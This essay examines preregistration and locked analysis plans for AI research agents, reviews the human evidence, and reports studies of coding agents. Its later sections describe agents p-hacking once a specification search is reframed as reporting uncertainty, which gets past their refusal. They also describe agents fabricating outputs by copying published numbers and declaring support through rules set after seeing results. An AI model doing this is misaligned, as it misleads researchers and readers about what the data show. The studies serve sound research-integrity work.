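# Preregistration and Cryptographically Locked Analysis Plans for AI Research Agents

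## What preregistration is, and why it is proposed for AI research agents

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date that other people can check, before seeing the data. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that runs one of the main registries, includes in its description that the plan is submitted to a registry, a third-party archive that stores dated plans. Medicine has long required preregistration for clinical trials. Psychologists and economists took it up later, after other teams repeated published studies and failed to reproduce many of the findings. Some researchers now propose it for AI research agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop to carry out research steps such as choosing, coding and reporting an analysis.

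Suppose an economist wants to know whether raising the minimum wage affects employment. She gives an agent her data and asks it to find something interesting. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe what typically follows: the agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on an estimate to report. Suppose this agent tries twenty analyses, for teenagers and adults, restaurants and shops, hours worked and people employed, and that the minimum wage had no effect on any of these groups. One analysis, of teenagers in small firms, still gives a p-value of 0.03, and the agent reports that one.

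### The p-value and its hidden condition

A p-value measures how unusual the data would be if there were no effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that a test statistic would have been at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the statistical model were correct, including the hypothesis under test. The test statistic is a number that measures the distance between the data and the model's predictions. The hypothesis under test is usually the null hypothesis, that the effect is zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is.

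When the null hypothesis is true and the test is well calibrated, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single test has a 5% chance of giving p of 0.05 or less. The chance that twenty independent tests all stay above 0.05 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The smallest of the twenty p-values is 0.03 or lower in 46% of such searches (1 − 0.97²⁰). The economist's result therefore seems to have had a 3% chance of arising by luck, when the chance across the whole search was nearly one in two. Twenty analyses of a single dataset overlap, and their p-values tend to move together, so the real figures are usually somewhat lower. The error rate falls to 5% only if all twenty analyses always lead to the same conclusion.

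The fault is hard to see because the reported analysis may contain no mistake. Greenland and colleagues count among the assumptions behind a p-value that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. Gunsilius and colleagues put this formally. If q is an analysis fixed without regard to the data D, and its null hypothesis is true, then

Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α) ≤ α

for any threshold α. If the agent picks its analysis Q after looking at D, the relevant quantity becomes Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α | Q = q), the error rate among those datasets on which the agent picks q, and nothing holds that at α.

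They give an example with only two candidate analyses. The agent picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's own p-value, and otherwise picks the second, so it is more likely to pick the first when p is low. Over many datasets with no effect, it picks the first analysis half the time. In those cases, p falls at or below a value u with probability 2u − u². For u = 0.05 this is 9.75%, so a mild preference between two options nearly doubles the error rate. An agent can inflate the error rate in this way without hunting for significance, just by trying a few specifications and revising in light of the results.

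*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference, which seems mathematically right. The inequality above does not depend on a registry or a date. An analyst who settles on one test, tells nobody and runs it has a valid p-value. Even a selected result can be corrected if the selection rule is known. In the two-analysis example, replacing p with 2p − p² restores exact validity. But the analyst cannot show a reader that she ran only one test, and the economist does not know her agent's selection rule. Preregistration gives outsiders evidence that the condition held.

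### P-hacking, HARKing and honest exploration

P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* describes a second common form, recruiting more subjects into an existing study to lower the p-value. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. The economist's agent would be HARKing if it found that small firms lay off teenagers first and then opened its report with that as a prediction. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes this as circular, because the researcher finds a relationship by searching the data, turns it into a hypothesis, and then "tests" it on the same data.

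Neither practice requires bad faith. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) draws on the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who use the term "garden of forking paths" for the large set of defensible choices open to an analyst. An analyst who lets the data guide each choice faces the problem of multiple tests, even without intending to search for a favorable result.

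The remedy is to separate exploratory analysis, which looks for hypotheses in the data, from confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) call the results of exploratory analysis postdictions and those of confirmatory analysis predictions, and argue that mistaking one for the other makes findings less credible. Researchers mainly want to avoid missing a real effect when exploring, and to avoid reporting a false one when confirming. The Center for Open Science counts work as exploratory once a researcher begins to change how the hypothesis is tested, even slightly. Exploratory results are still useful. Had the agent reported all twenty analyses and labelled the result for teenagers as exploratory, the economist could have tested it on fresh data.

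*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates two practices that are often both called preregistration. Recording a prediction helps show that the data used to test a theory did not also shape it, while recording an analysis plan controls the rate of false positives. A plan can do this even in a study that makes no prediction, and predicting the result correctly has no effect on that rate. An agent that logged "the minimum wage reduces employment" and then ran its twenty analyses would have preregistered a prediction without controlling its false-positive rate.

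### Four forms of commitment

Preregistration means different things in different fields. In economics, it means only entering a project in a registry before the intervention begins, according to *Pre-analysis plans*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations. A **registry entry** in the American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials can record the primary outcomes, the experimental design, the method of randomisation and the sample size. The entry shows that the study exists and what it set out to measure, but it may leave open which regression the researchers will run, whom they will exclude and which subgroups they will examine.

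Researchers settle such matters in a **pre-analysis plan**. They normally file it before the intervention starts, and at the latest before they begin to analyse the data. Because the plan needs a timestamp, they usually attach it to the registry entry. J-PAL cites an estimate that writing a detailed plan takes two to four weeks. Researchers disagree about how binding the plan should be. Banerjee and colleagues, whom J-PAL follows on much of its advice, would treat it more as a record of first intentions than as a binding commitment. The Center for Open Science uses "preregistration" to mean both the plan and its registration. This wider meaning is the useful one for agents, because the plan covers the choice of analysis, which an agent can vary with little effort.

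In a **registered report**, peer reviewers assess the plan before anyone has results. If they approve it, the journal accepts the paper in principle and promises to publish it whatever the outcome, so long as the researchers follow the described method. Cambridge University Press' *FAQs for registered reports* explains that registering a plan alone makes the work more transparent but still lets editors and reviewers favour positive results. Once a paper has been accepted in principle, the researchers have much less reason to chase a small p-value.

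A **hashed plan** is a file from which software has computed a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file changes. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that analyse brain scans. The agent first translates a question into a machine-readable plan. Software then checks that the required fields are there, computes the hash and locks the plan before any code reads the outcome data. In one example, the question is whether the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. The plan specifies the measurement, the two groups, the expected direction and a single comparison. It also specifies five variables to adjust for (age, sex, intracranial volume, scan site and scanner), one dataset for the first test and another for the replication. A hash doesn't show whether a plan is sound, but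 a team can combine hashing with other forms of preregistration by also depositing the plan in a registry and sending it to reviewers.

### What research agents do now

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) reports five runs in which an off-the-shelf coding agent chose its own question, carried out the study and produced a revised paper. The instructions described the research area in a sentence or two, as societal problems that open data could illuminate. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions across the runs. In each run it picked one, did the study on a laptop and drafted a paper within a twelve-hour limit, with no research advice from humans. It then revised the draft after a review by an agent built on a different company's model. The agent had to commit its plans to a version-controlled record before running the experiments that used them, and to list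 a hash for every file. The reviewing agent checked that plans came before results. These safeguards still relied heavily on instructions. The agent also judged its own candidate questions, and Fujimura notes that nothing enforced those checks.

Researchers already commonly delegate part of their work to agents. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. Wei and colleagues find that existing agent systems for brain imaging check that the code runs and that the reported numbers match its output, then let a language model decide which results are worth reporting. If an agent ran twenty analyses and reported only one, that result would pass both checks as long as it was computed correctly.

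The first reason to preregister an AI agent's research is the speed at which agents can search for a result. Running twenty analyses takes a human analyst long enough to discourage some of the searching, but an agent can do it in an afternoon. Gunsilius and colleagues found that frontier agents told to produce a compelling finding reported significant results from pure noise more often than not. Agents also allow two safeguards that few supervisors could arrange for a human colleague. The plan can be executable code, which leaves less to interpretation than prose, and whoever runs the agent can withhold the data until the plan is fixed.

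Gunsilius and colleagues accept that specifying the whole analysis in advance would remove the agent's selection, but object that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful, and that people do not typically use agents this way. These objections are strongest for exploratory work, where a locked plan has little benefit anyway, and weaker when someone wants to present the result as a test.

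### Three activities with one name

An agent can preregister its own analysis. The economist's agent would have done so if it had fixed one population, one outcome and one test before opening the files. This is different from people preregistering experiments on AI agents, or studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to score open-ended survey answers.

Fujimura's work contains two of these. The agent committed plans for its own studies, and Fujimura preregistered four of the runs as an experiment on the agent. Fujimura later amended that registration to include an earlier pilot run. An amendment should come before the results it affects, but Fujimura had already seen three of those results, so the paper reports the amendment as a deviation from the plan.

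Experiments on AI agents raise the same problem, because they too can be repeated quickly and cheaply. Vaccaro ran a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, in 2,430 versions that varied the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. This shows how much a researcher's choices can change the result, but not how often researchers exploit that freedom or how far a registered plan would stop them. Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that something has to replace that limit. Her argument is stronger for an agent analysing an existing dataset. A sceptic can rerun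 a cheap experiment on AI agents and get new data, but rerunning the teenage-employment regression on the economist's files will return 0.03 every time.

In Vaccaro's preregistration template for studies that use a model as an instrument, researchers fix the scoring prompt and the exact model version, and state in advance what they will do when the model refuses or when scores disagree. An agent that classifies texts as part of its analysis needs the same entries in its plan. Otherwise, it can change the measurement without changing the statistical test.

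### Four questions about any locked plan

*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three key features of preregistration: specifying the design and analysis beforehand, posting the plan in a discoverable repository before observing the outcomes, and reporting every planned analysis. The second feature combines two claims, that the plan was made early enough and that its author had not seen the results. For an agent, one can easily be true without the other, so a reader of a finding with a locked plan has four things to check instead of three.

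- **Is the plan complete?** A plan to "test whether the minimum wage affects employment" leaves all twenty analyses available.
- **Is its date provable?** If the only evidence is a file on the economist's own machine, she or her agent could have written it after the search.
- **Were the data unseen?** An agent could run its twenty analyses in the morning, write a plan for the winner at noon and register it, with a genuine timestamp, before an "official" run. Vaccaro concedes that nothing stops human researchers from doing the same. With existing data, the Center for Open Science warns, a reader cannot know how much the analyst already knew.
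- **Was the plan followed, and reported in full?** The Center gives the example of a researcher who plans 100 tests and runs them all. Five come out below 0.05, about what chance alone would produce, and the paper discusses only those five.

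## What preregistration has achieved in human research

A 1997 US law first required researchers to register certain medical trials, and preregistration spread through psychology and economics in the 2010s. Enough registered studies now exist to compare with unregistered ones. P-hacking seldom leaves direct evidence in a published paper, so these comparisons rely on indirect signs: the share of studies that support their hypotheses, a surplus of p-values just under 0.05, or differences between the plan and the paper. Researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister in any of these comparisons, so those who chose to may also have been more careful, better funded or interested in different questions.

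### Medicine

The sharpest contrast comes from heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure a trial sets out to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, opened in 2000. All 25 later trials were registered there before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

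Kaplan and Irvin suggest that investigators in the earlier period could measure many outcomes and then present the most successful one as the result. The 25 later trials give this some support, because in 12 of them the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

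Kaplan and Irvin also tested rival explanations. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Industry influence should have pushed results towards benefit, and 23 of the 25 later trials had industry funding or donated drugs. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the NHLBI had taken a more direct part in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, because registration arrived for every trial at once and its effect cannot be separated from those of other changes around 2000. Their list of start dates also shows that funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so those teams could not have registered until after their funding had started. Registration may have limited what they reported, but it probably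 had little influence on how they designed the trials.

Registering an outcome also achieves little if the published paper then reports a different one. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with its pre-trial protocol or, if none was public, with its registry entry. They judged the papers by CONSORT, a set of reporting rules that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes if the paper discloses the change, so the team counted only undeclared changes.

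Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy in outcome reporting. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without labelling them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their papers had included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. For one trial, the team found a different set of planned outcomes in each of two registries and a protocol from the same period.

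The sample was small, with three trials from one of the journals, and some editors disputed the team's methods. The team acknowledged two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. A more important limit is that undeclared changes are not necessarily biased. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, eight of which examined this question. In those eight, switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials. Registration did not prevent undeclared changes, even at journals that prohibited them, but it did allow outsiders to find them.

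### Economics and political science

In economics, a researcher can register a trial without filing an analysis plan, so registration and analysis plans can be studied separately. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles, which covered all the randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. For 83 of the articles, the trial had been registered before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included an analysis plan.

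One of their methods, the caliper test, looks at results close to the threshold for significance. It converts each result to a z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, and a z-statistic above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In a narrow band around 1.96, about as many results should fall just above the threshold as just below it. A surplus above it suggests p-hacking or publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones. The test cannot distinguish between the two, and it misses manipulation that carries a result well past the threshold.

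Registration alone made no detectable difference. Results near the significance threshold were about two percentage points less likely to be significant in registered trials, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.449). A second method estimates how many times as likely a significant result is to be published as a non-significant one. This ratio was 1.65 for registered trials and 1.67 for the rest.

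Among registered trials, the share of just-significant results was about ten percentage points lower in those with an analysis plan than in those without one. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without.

This evidence for plans is weaker than it first appears. The gap appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan also did no better on the caliper test than trials that had never been registered. On the publication measure, registered trials without a plan looked worse than unregistered ones (2.09 against 1.67), so part of the apparent benefit may come from an unusually poor comparison group. Brodeur and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they call both it and their whole study exploratory. They did file a plan after collecting the test statistics. They say they had not yet analysed the statistics at that point, but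 accept that they cannot prove this to a reader.

Registration alone may have achieved so little because registrations were often incomplete or late. About a third of the estimates in registered articles were for outcomes missing from the registration, and eight articles contained no registered outcomes. When Brodeur and colleagues counted only trials registered before they started, 29 of the 83 articles remained, and these still showed a bump in results near the 5% threshold.

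Plans may also lack detail. Ofosu and Posner (2021) examined 195 plans that researchers filed between 2011 and 2016 with the American Economic Association's registry and the Evidence in Governance and Politics network's registry, which political scientists use. According to Brodeur and colleagues, Ofosu and Posner judged the plans too incomplete to serve their purpose. In Ofosu and Posner's (2020) study of experimental working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, papers with plans were slightly less likely to be published but, other things equal, more likely to reach one of the top five economics journals.

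### Psychology

Preregistration in psychology normally includes an analysis plan, so its benefits should be easier to see there. In the closest comparison so far, researchers matched 193 studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same year. They excluded registered reports to isolate the effect of ordinary preregistration.

The researchers expected fewer positive results in the preregistered studies but did not find them. On average, 69% of the results in a preregistered study were positive, compared with 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.36, but that difference could be due to chance. The clear differences were in planning. About 55% of the preregistered studies included a power analysis, which calculates how many participants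 a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others.

Larger samples detect real effects more often, which could have masked a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result. The way the researchers counted results is a more serious concern. They took one result per registered hypothesis from preregistered studies, but nearly every statistical result from the others, which had no registered list. Minor results are probably significant less often than a paper's main result, so this method may have lowered the figure for unregistered studies and hidden a real difference. Two earlier comparisons did find a difference. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) put the share of positive results at 64% in preregistered studies and 79% in others, and Toth and colleagues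 (2021) put it at 48% and 66%. Both included registered reports among the preregistered studies, so ordinary preregistration may account for only part of the gap.

An early preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* usually did not mean that a study had gone entirely as planned. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the 27 studies that received one between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. These were early adopters at a single journal, and the count does not separate trivial deviations from serious ones.

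Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* reviews several studies with larger samples, which found similar results. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023) found that about half of preregistered psychology studies did not report all their registered hypotheses. In a later study of some 300 papers, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) found that undisclosed deviations were frequent and that plans often lacked detail. Researchers also leave some choices out of their plans because they don't notice them. Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024) observed researchers working on a preregistered medical trial in the Netherlands and saw them make some decisions without considering that there were alternatives.

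Advocates of preregistration have also misreported what they preregistered. Protzko and colleagues (2023), including Center for Open Science co-founder Brian Nosek, reported that new findings in psychology replicated at a high rate when laboratories used preregistration, large samples and other rigorous methods. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The team had written that they preregistered their analyses, but they had not preregistered those supporting the main claim. The false statement passed peer review even though the project had registered documents.

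### Registered reports

Registered reports, which journals accept before anyone has results, show a much larger difference. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, 96% would be surprisingly high, because many psychology studies have too few participants to detect a real effect reliably.

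Scheel and colleagues find it plausible that less publication bias and fewer false positives explain much of the gap. But authors choose the format themselves, and a guarantee of publication is most useful to someone whose hypothesis may well fail, so registered reports may attract riskier ideas. They may also attract researchers who would have reported honestly in any format. Rating the hypotheses for plausibility beforehand would help account for riskier ideas, and comparing registered reports with ordinary papers by the same authors would help account for differences between researchers.

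The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published an early form of registered report alongside ordinary articles from 1976 to 1992. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that the registered reports contained fewer significant results than the ordinary articles. If psychic powers do not exist, riskier hypotheses in the registered reports cannot explain the difference, because every hypothesis that predicts a psychic effect is equally false. The difference could still have arisen because more careful researchers preferred the format.

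Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 scientists to rate the quality of registered reports and ordinary papers on 19 criteria, after partly concealing which was which. Registered reports had higher average scores on all 19. The gap was large for methodological rigour and overall quality, but too small to distinguish from chance for novelty and creativity. Reviewers who described themselves as neutral or sceptical about the format gave similar ratings. Other researchers reran the shared code of 35 registered reports in psychology and reproduced the published numbers for 57% of them, compared with 31% in an earlier check of ordinary articles. Journals that offer the format often have stricter rules on sharing data and code, which may explain some of that difference.

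### The dispute over its value

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. "Is preregistration worthwhile?" (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, and that using statistical tests correctly cannot provide that explanation. Chris Donkin, a co-author, has since argued that a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the statistical model matches what the theory implies. In much of psychology, he says, that match is loose, and preregistering the test does not improve it. He also sees little reason to expect writing a plan to lead researchers to better theories.

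According to Maziarz, Mark Rubin objects that readers do not need to know whether researchers chose a method before or after seeing the data, provided the researchers can show their integrity in other ways. Rubin and Donkin (2024) add that exploratory tests can be more convincing than confirmatory ones, partly because a researcher who is openly exploring has less reason to force a significant result.

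Daniel Lakens, a co-author of the registered-reports comparison, replies that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, an idea he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. The search through twenty minimum-wage analyses was not severe, because it could easily have produced a significant result even if there were no real effect. A reader who sees only that result needs a plan to tell whether it came from a search or from a single planned test. Lakens accepts that researchers can avoid bias by other means, but in his view preregistration lets others check whether they did.

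This answers Rubin's first point well, since a stranger can seldom get proof of integrity "in other ways". It answers Szollosi and colleagues only in part, because a severe test of a badly specified model still provides little evidence about the theory behind it. However, many useful questions, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, need very little theory.

Rubin (2025) also objects that preregistration helps readers judge severity only if researchers may not deviate from the plan. Lakens (2024) thinks some deviations make a conclusion more valid, for example when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Both points seem right. When a researcher discloses a deviation, readers know that the test changed, but not what other changes the researcher would have made had the results looked different. They therefore can't be sure how severe the new test is, even if the change improved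 the analysis.

Lakens also argues that it is too early to test whether preregistration reduces bias, because so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. That is a fair reason not to treat the 193 matched pairs as a refutation, and to be cautious about favourable comparisons too. It also implies that preregistration as researchers commonly practise it may achieve little.

Gelman (2024), in *Preregistration is a floor, not a ceiling*, finds preregistration valuable in his own work but thinks people have oversold it. A plan sets out the minimum that a researcher will do and does not prevent further analysis. He does not expect preregistration to rescue weak research. He argues that if some notorious studies had been preregistered, their results would have been just as inconclusive, but more visibly so. He also recalls that Nosek and colleagues found a striking, significant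 result in an unregistered experiment, ran a preregistered replication before publishing the result, and saw the effect disappear.

Preregistration also has drawbacks. Gelman quotes the political scientist Rose McDermott, who argues that it burdens junior and poorly funded researchers and restricts creativity. Registered reports, at least, do not seem to exclude junior researchers. At the neuroscience journal *Cortex*, early-career researchers led 78% of the registered reports submitted, compared with 67% of ordinary articles. In a comment on Gelman's post, a journal editor says that authors sometimes insist on keeping an incorrect analysis because they had registered it.

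Maziarz argues that even a perfect plan, followed exactly, limits selection only within a study, and that selection can also happen across studies. Results often depend on small choices of design and analysis, and journals reward novel findings. Researchers who know their field can guess which choices will produce a novel result and register those, a practice he calls "pre-hacking". Even without pre-hacking, if twenty teams each register and run one test of an effect that does not exist, one of them should reach significance on average at the 5% threshold. This doesn't make an individual plan less useful, but a reader interpreting one significant result still needs to know how many other teams tested the same effect.

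### Which features went with better results

**Detail** has mixed support. In economics, studies with a plan had fewer just-significant results than studies that were only registered. But Brodeur and colleagues found no clear relationship between how specifically researchers had described their outcomes and p-hacking at the 5% threshold. Trials whose registration discussed sample size showed less publication bias (a ratio of 1.38 against 1.77) but did no better on the caliper test. Psychologists routinely write plans, yet the matched comparison in their field found no fall in positive results. Detail is probably necessary, since a plan cannot rule out choices it does not mention, but on this evidence it is not enough.

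**Mandates** have also had mixed results. The heart trials changed sharply once registration became compulsory, and Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced sponsor-related bias in drug trials. Fang and Humphreys (2015), in an unpublished study, found no change in p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began requiring registration. These findings are compatible if compulsory registration mainly stops researchers from switching outcomes but leaves them free to adjust how they analyze the registered outcome.

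A mandate's value also depends on what it requires and when. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration of field experiments since January 2018. Over the next four years, only 35% of the test statistics from randomised trials in those journals came from studies registered before the trial ended. Brodeur and colleagues warn that a rule requiring analysis plans might not reproduce the benefits they found, because the researchers in their sample had chosen to write them.

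The case for **outside checking** is strong, but little direct evidence supports it. The medical trials and the psychology badges show that undeclared changes are common when nobody systematically compares the paper with the plan. At the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where 86% of the trials had a public protocol before they started, papers correctly reported 96% of primary outcomes, the best figure of the five journals, but only 47% of secondary outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that journals check compliance as some already verify data, but acknowledge that this would take up reviewers' time.

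**Review before results** was associated with the largest difference, the gap between 44% and 96% in psychology. But a registered report combines several safeguards. Researchers write a detailed plan, reviewers improve it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, and reviewers later check the finished paper against the plan. No study has yet separated the effects of these steps, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain with only one or two of them.

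## How far the human evidence carries over to AI agents

The results from medicine, economics and psychology all concern human researchers. The usual argument for preregistration assumes that these researchers are tempted to search their data for a significant result, and that a public promise restrains them because breaking it would damage their reputation. It also assumes that others can find out if they break the promise, and that each extra analysis takes time and effort, which limits the search even without a plan. An AI research agent has no career or reputation, its user can order another analysis with very little time or effort, and software can record every command it runs. Some of these differences weaken the argument for preregistration and others strengthen it.

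### Do agents search for significance?

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on data from four published political science papers. Those papers had found little or no effect, so a strong result would be a sign of p-hacking. Eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find something. Each agent analysed each paper's data ten times under each prompt, for a total of 640 sessions.

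Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that two AI agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and even when the prompt asked outright for significant results. The agents refused that request, calling it scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented a search through alternative specifications as a way to report uncertainty, both agents searched systematically instead of refusing, and their estimates grew. The inflation was greater where a study's design left the analyst more choices.

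A researcher could write the reworded prompt in good faith. Economists often check how much an estimate changes under other reasonable specifications, which is sound as long as they report the whole range. Presenting the largest estimate as the finding is p-hacking. An agent that refuses only what it recognises as misconduct will miss such cases, much as people overlook their own forking paths. A plan that fixes the specification works however the user phrases the request, provided the agent follows the plan.

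Agents may need a plan even under ordinary prompts, although Asher's agents gave stable results under them. In tests on pure noise by Gunsilius and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, explicitly tried to restrain its search when it analysed data on immigration and support for welfare, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose the same analysis again when that analysis was significant. The two studies' results may differ because of their tasks. Asher's agents re-examined effects that published papers had already defined, while an agent asked for a compelling finding has to decide what to look for. The models also differ, and results about one model may not hold for the next.

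The problem also appears in machine learning research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments on two open-source AI scientist systems, which automate the whole path from hypothesis to finished paper. They tested for four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks (standard test sets), letting test data leak into training, misusing performance metrics, and selecting results after the fact. They found several of these faults, some more severe than others. Picking a benchmark or a metric after seeing the scores does the same damage as picking an outcome after seeing the p-values, so a plan for this kind of work has to name the benchmark and the metric.

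Agents under pressure can also fabricate results, which is worse than searching for a favorable analysis. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex could reproduce published results from the original materials. In some cases, the agents correctly reported that they could not complete the analysis. When the prompt pushed them to confirm the published result, both agents dropped that assessment and fabricated plausible but wrong outputs, copying numbers from the paper to fill the gaps. A locked plan would not have prevented this, because an agent can claim to have followed the plan and still invent the result. To guard against fabrication, someone must be able to rerun the code and get the same number.

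### From the estimate to the verdict

An agent can also run an honest analysis and then misdescribe it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps. They reused a well-known exercise in which 73 human teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with estimates ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers gave the task to Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Each agent did it twenty times under each of three prompts, and every run produced a plan, a script, a table of estimates and a written conclusion.

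One prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and favoured tougher immigration laws. Both agents' average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 standard deviations with the plain prompt to −0.007 with the stated belief. Human teams with anti-immigration views had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The human gap is small, but it is in the direction of the researchers' views.

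Another prompt, which the team called "confirmatory", told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table compares this prompt with the plain one. An estimate counts as significantly negative if its entire 95% confidence interval is below zero.

| | Claude Code, plain | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, plain | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
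| Average share of estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, and the difference could be due to chance, but its conclusions reversed. Someone who checked only the regressions would have thought the prompt harmless. The prompt hardly changed Codex's estimates or conclusions.

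Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which results will count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Of the 12 confirmatory runs whose plans had no such rule, at least 10 concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

Judging by their own counts, omission is only part of the explanation. Even if all 12 of those runs reached a supportive verdict, at least six of the 18 supportive verdicts must have come from the eight runs that had a rule. Under the plain prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached a supportive verdict. The rules the agent wrote under the confirmatory prompt therefore gave little protection. They tended to be easier to satisfy, and the agent often ignored them. The number of plans that required a set number of significant outcomes fell from six to two,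 and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. One run declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction, a standard it introduced after seeing them. All 18 came from the same surveys, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 16 separate studies would be.

Codex's rules show another weakness. Under the confirmatory prompt, it more often accepted a significant result on either of two measures, the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving. If immigration has no effect, a single estimate will be significantly negative 2.5% of the time, and at least one of two independent estimates will be significantly negative 4.9% of the time. The agent can state such a rule in advance, follow it exactly, and still nearly double the chance of a false positive.

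A plan for an agent therefore has to specify the rule for reaching a verdict as well as the regression, and that rule should come from someone who has not told the agent which answer to find. The experiment covers only one research question, and Claude Code was following an explicit request for supportive results in the confirmatory prompt. The 73 human teams received no such request, so the experiment has no direct human equivalent. But people's conclusions can also drift from their estimates. In the original exercise, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

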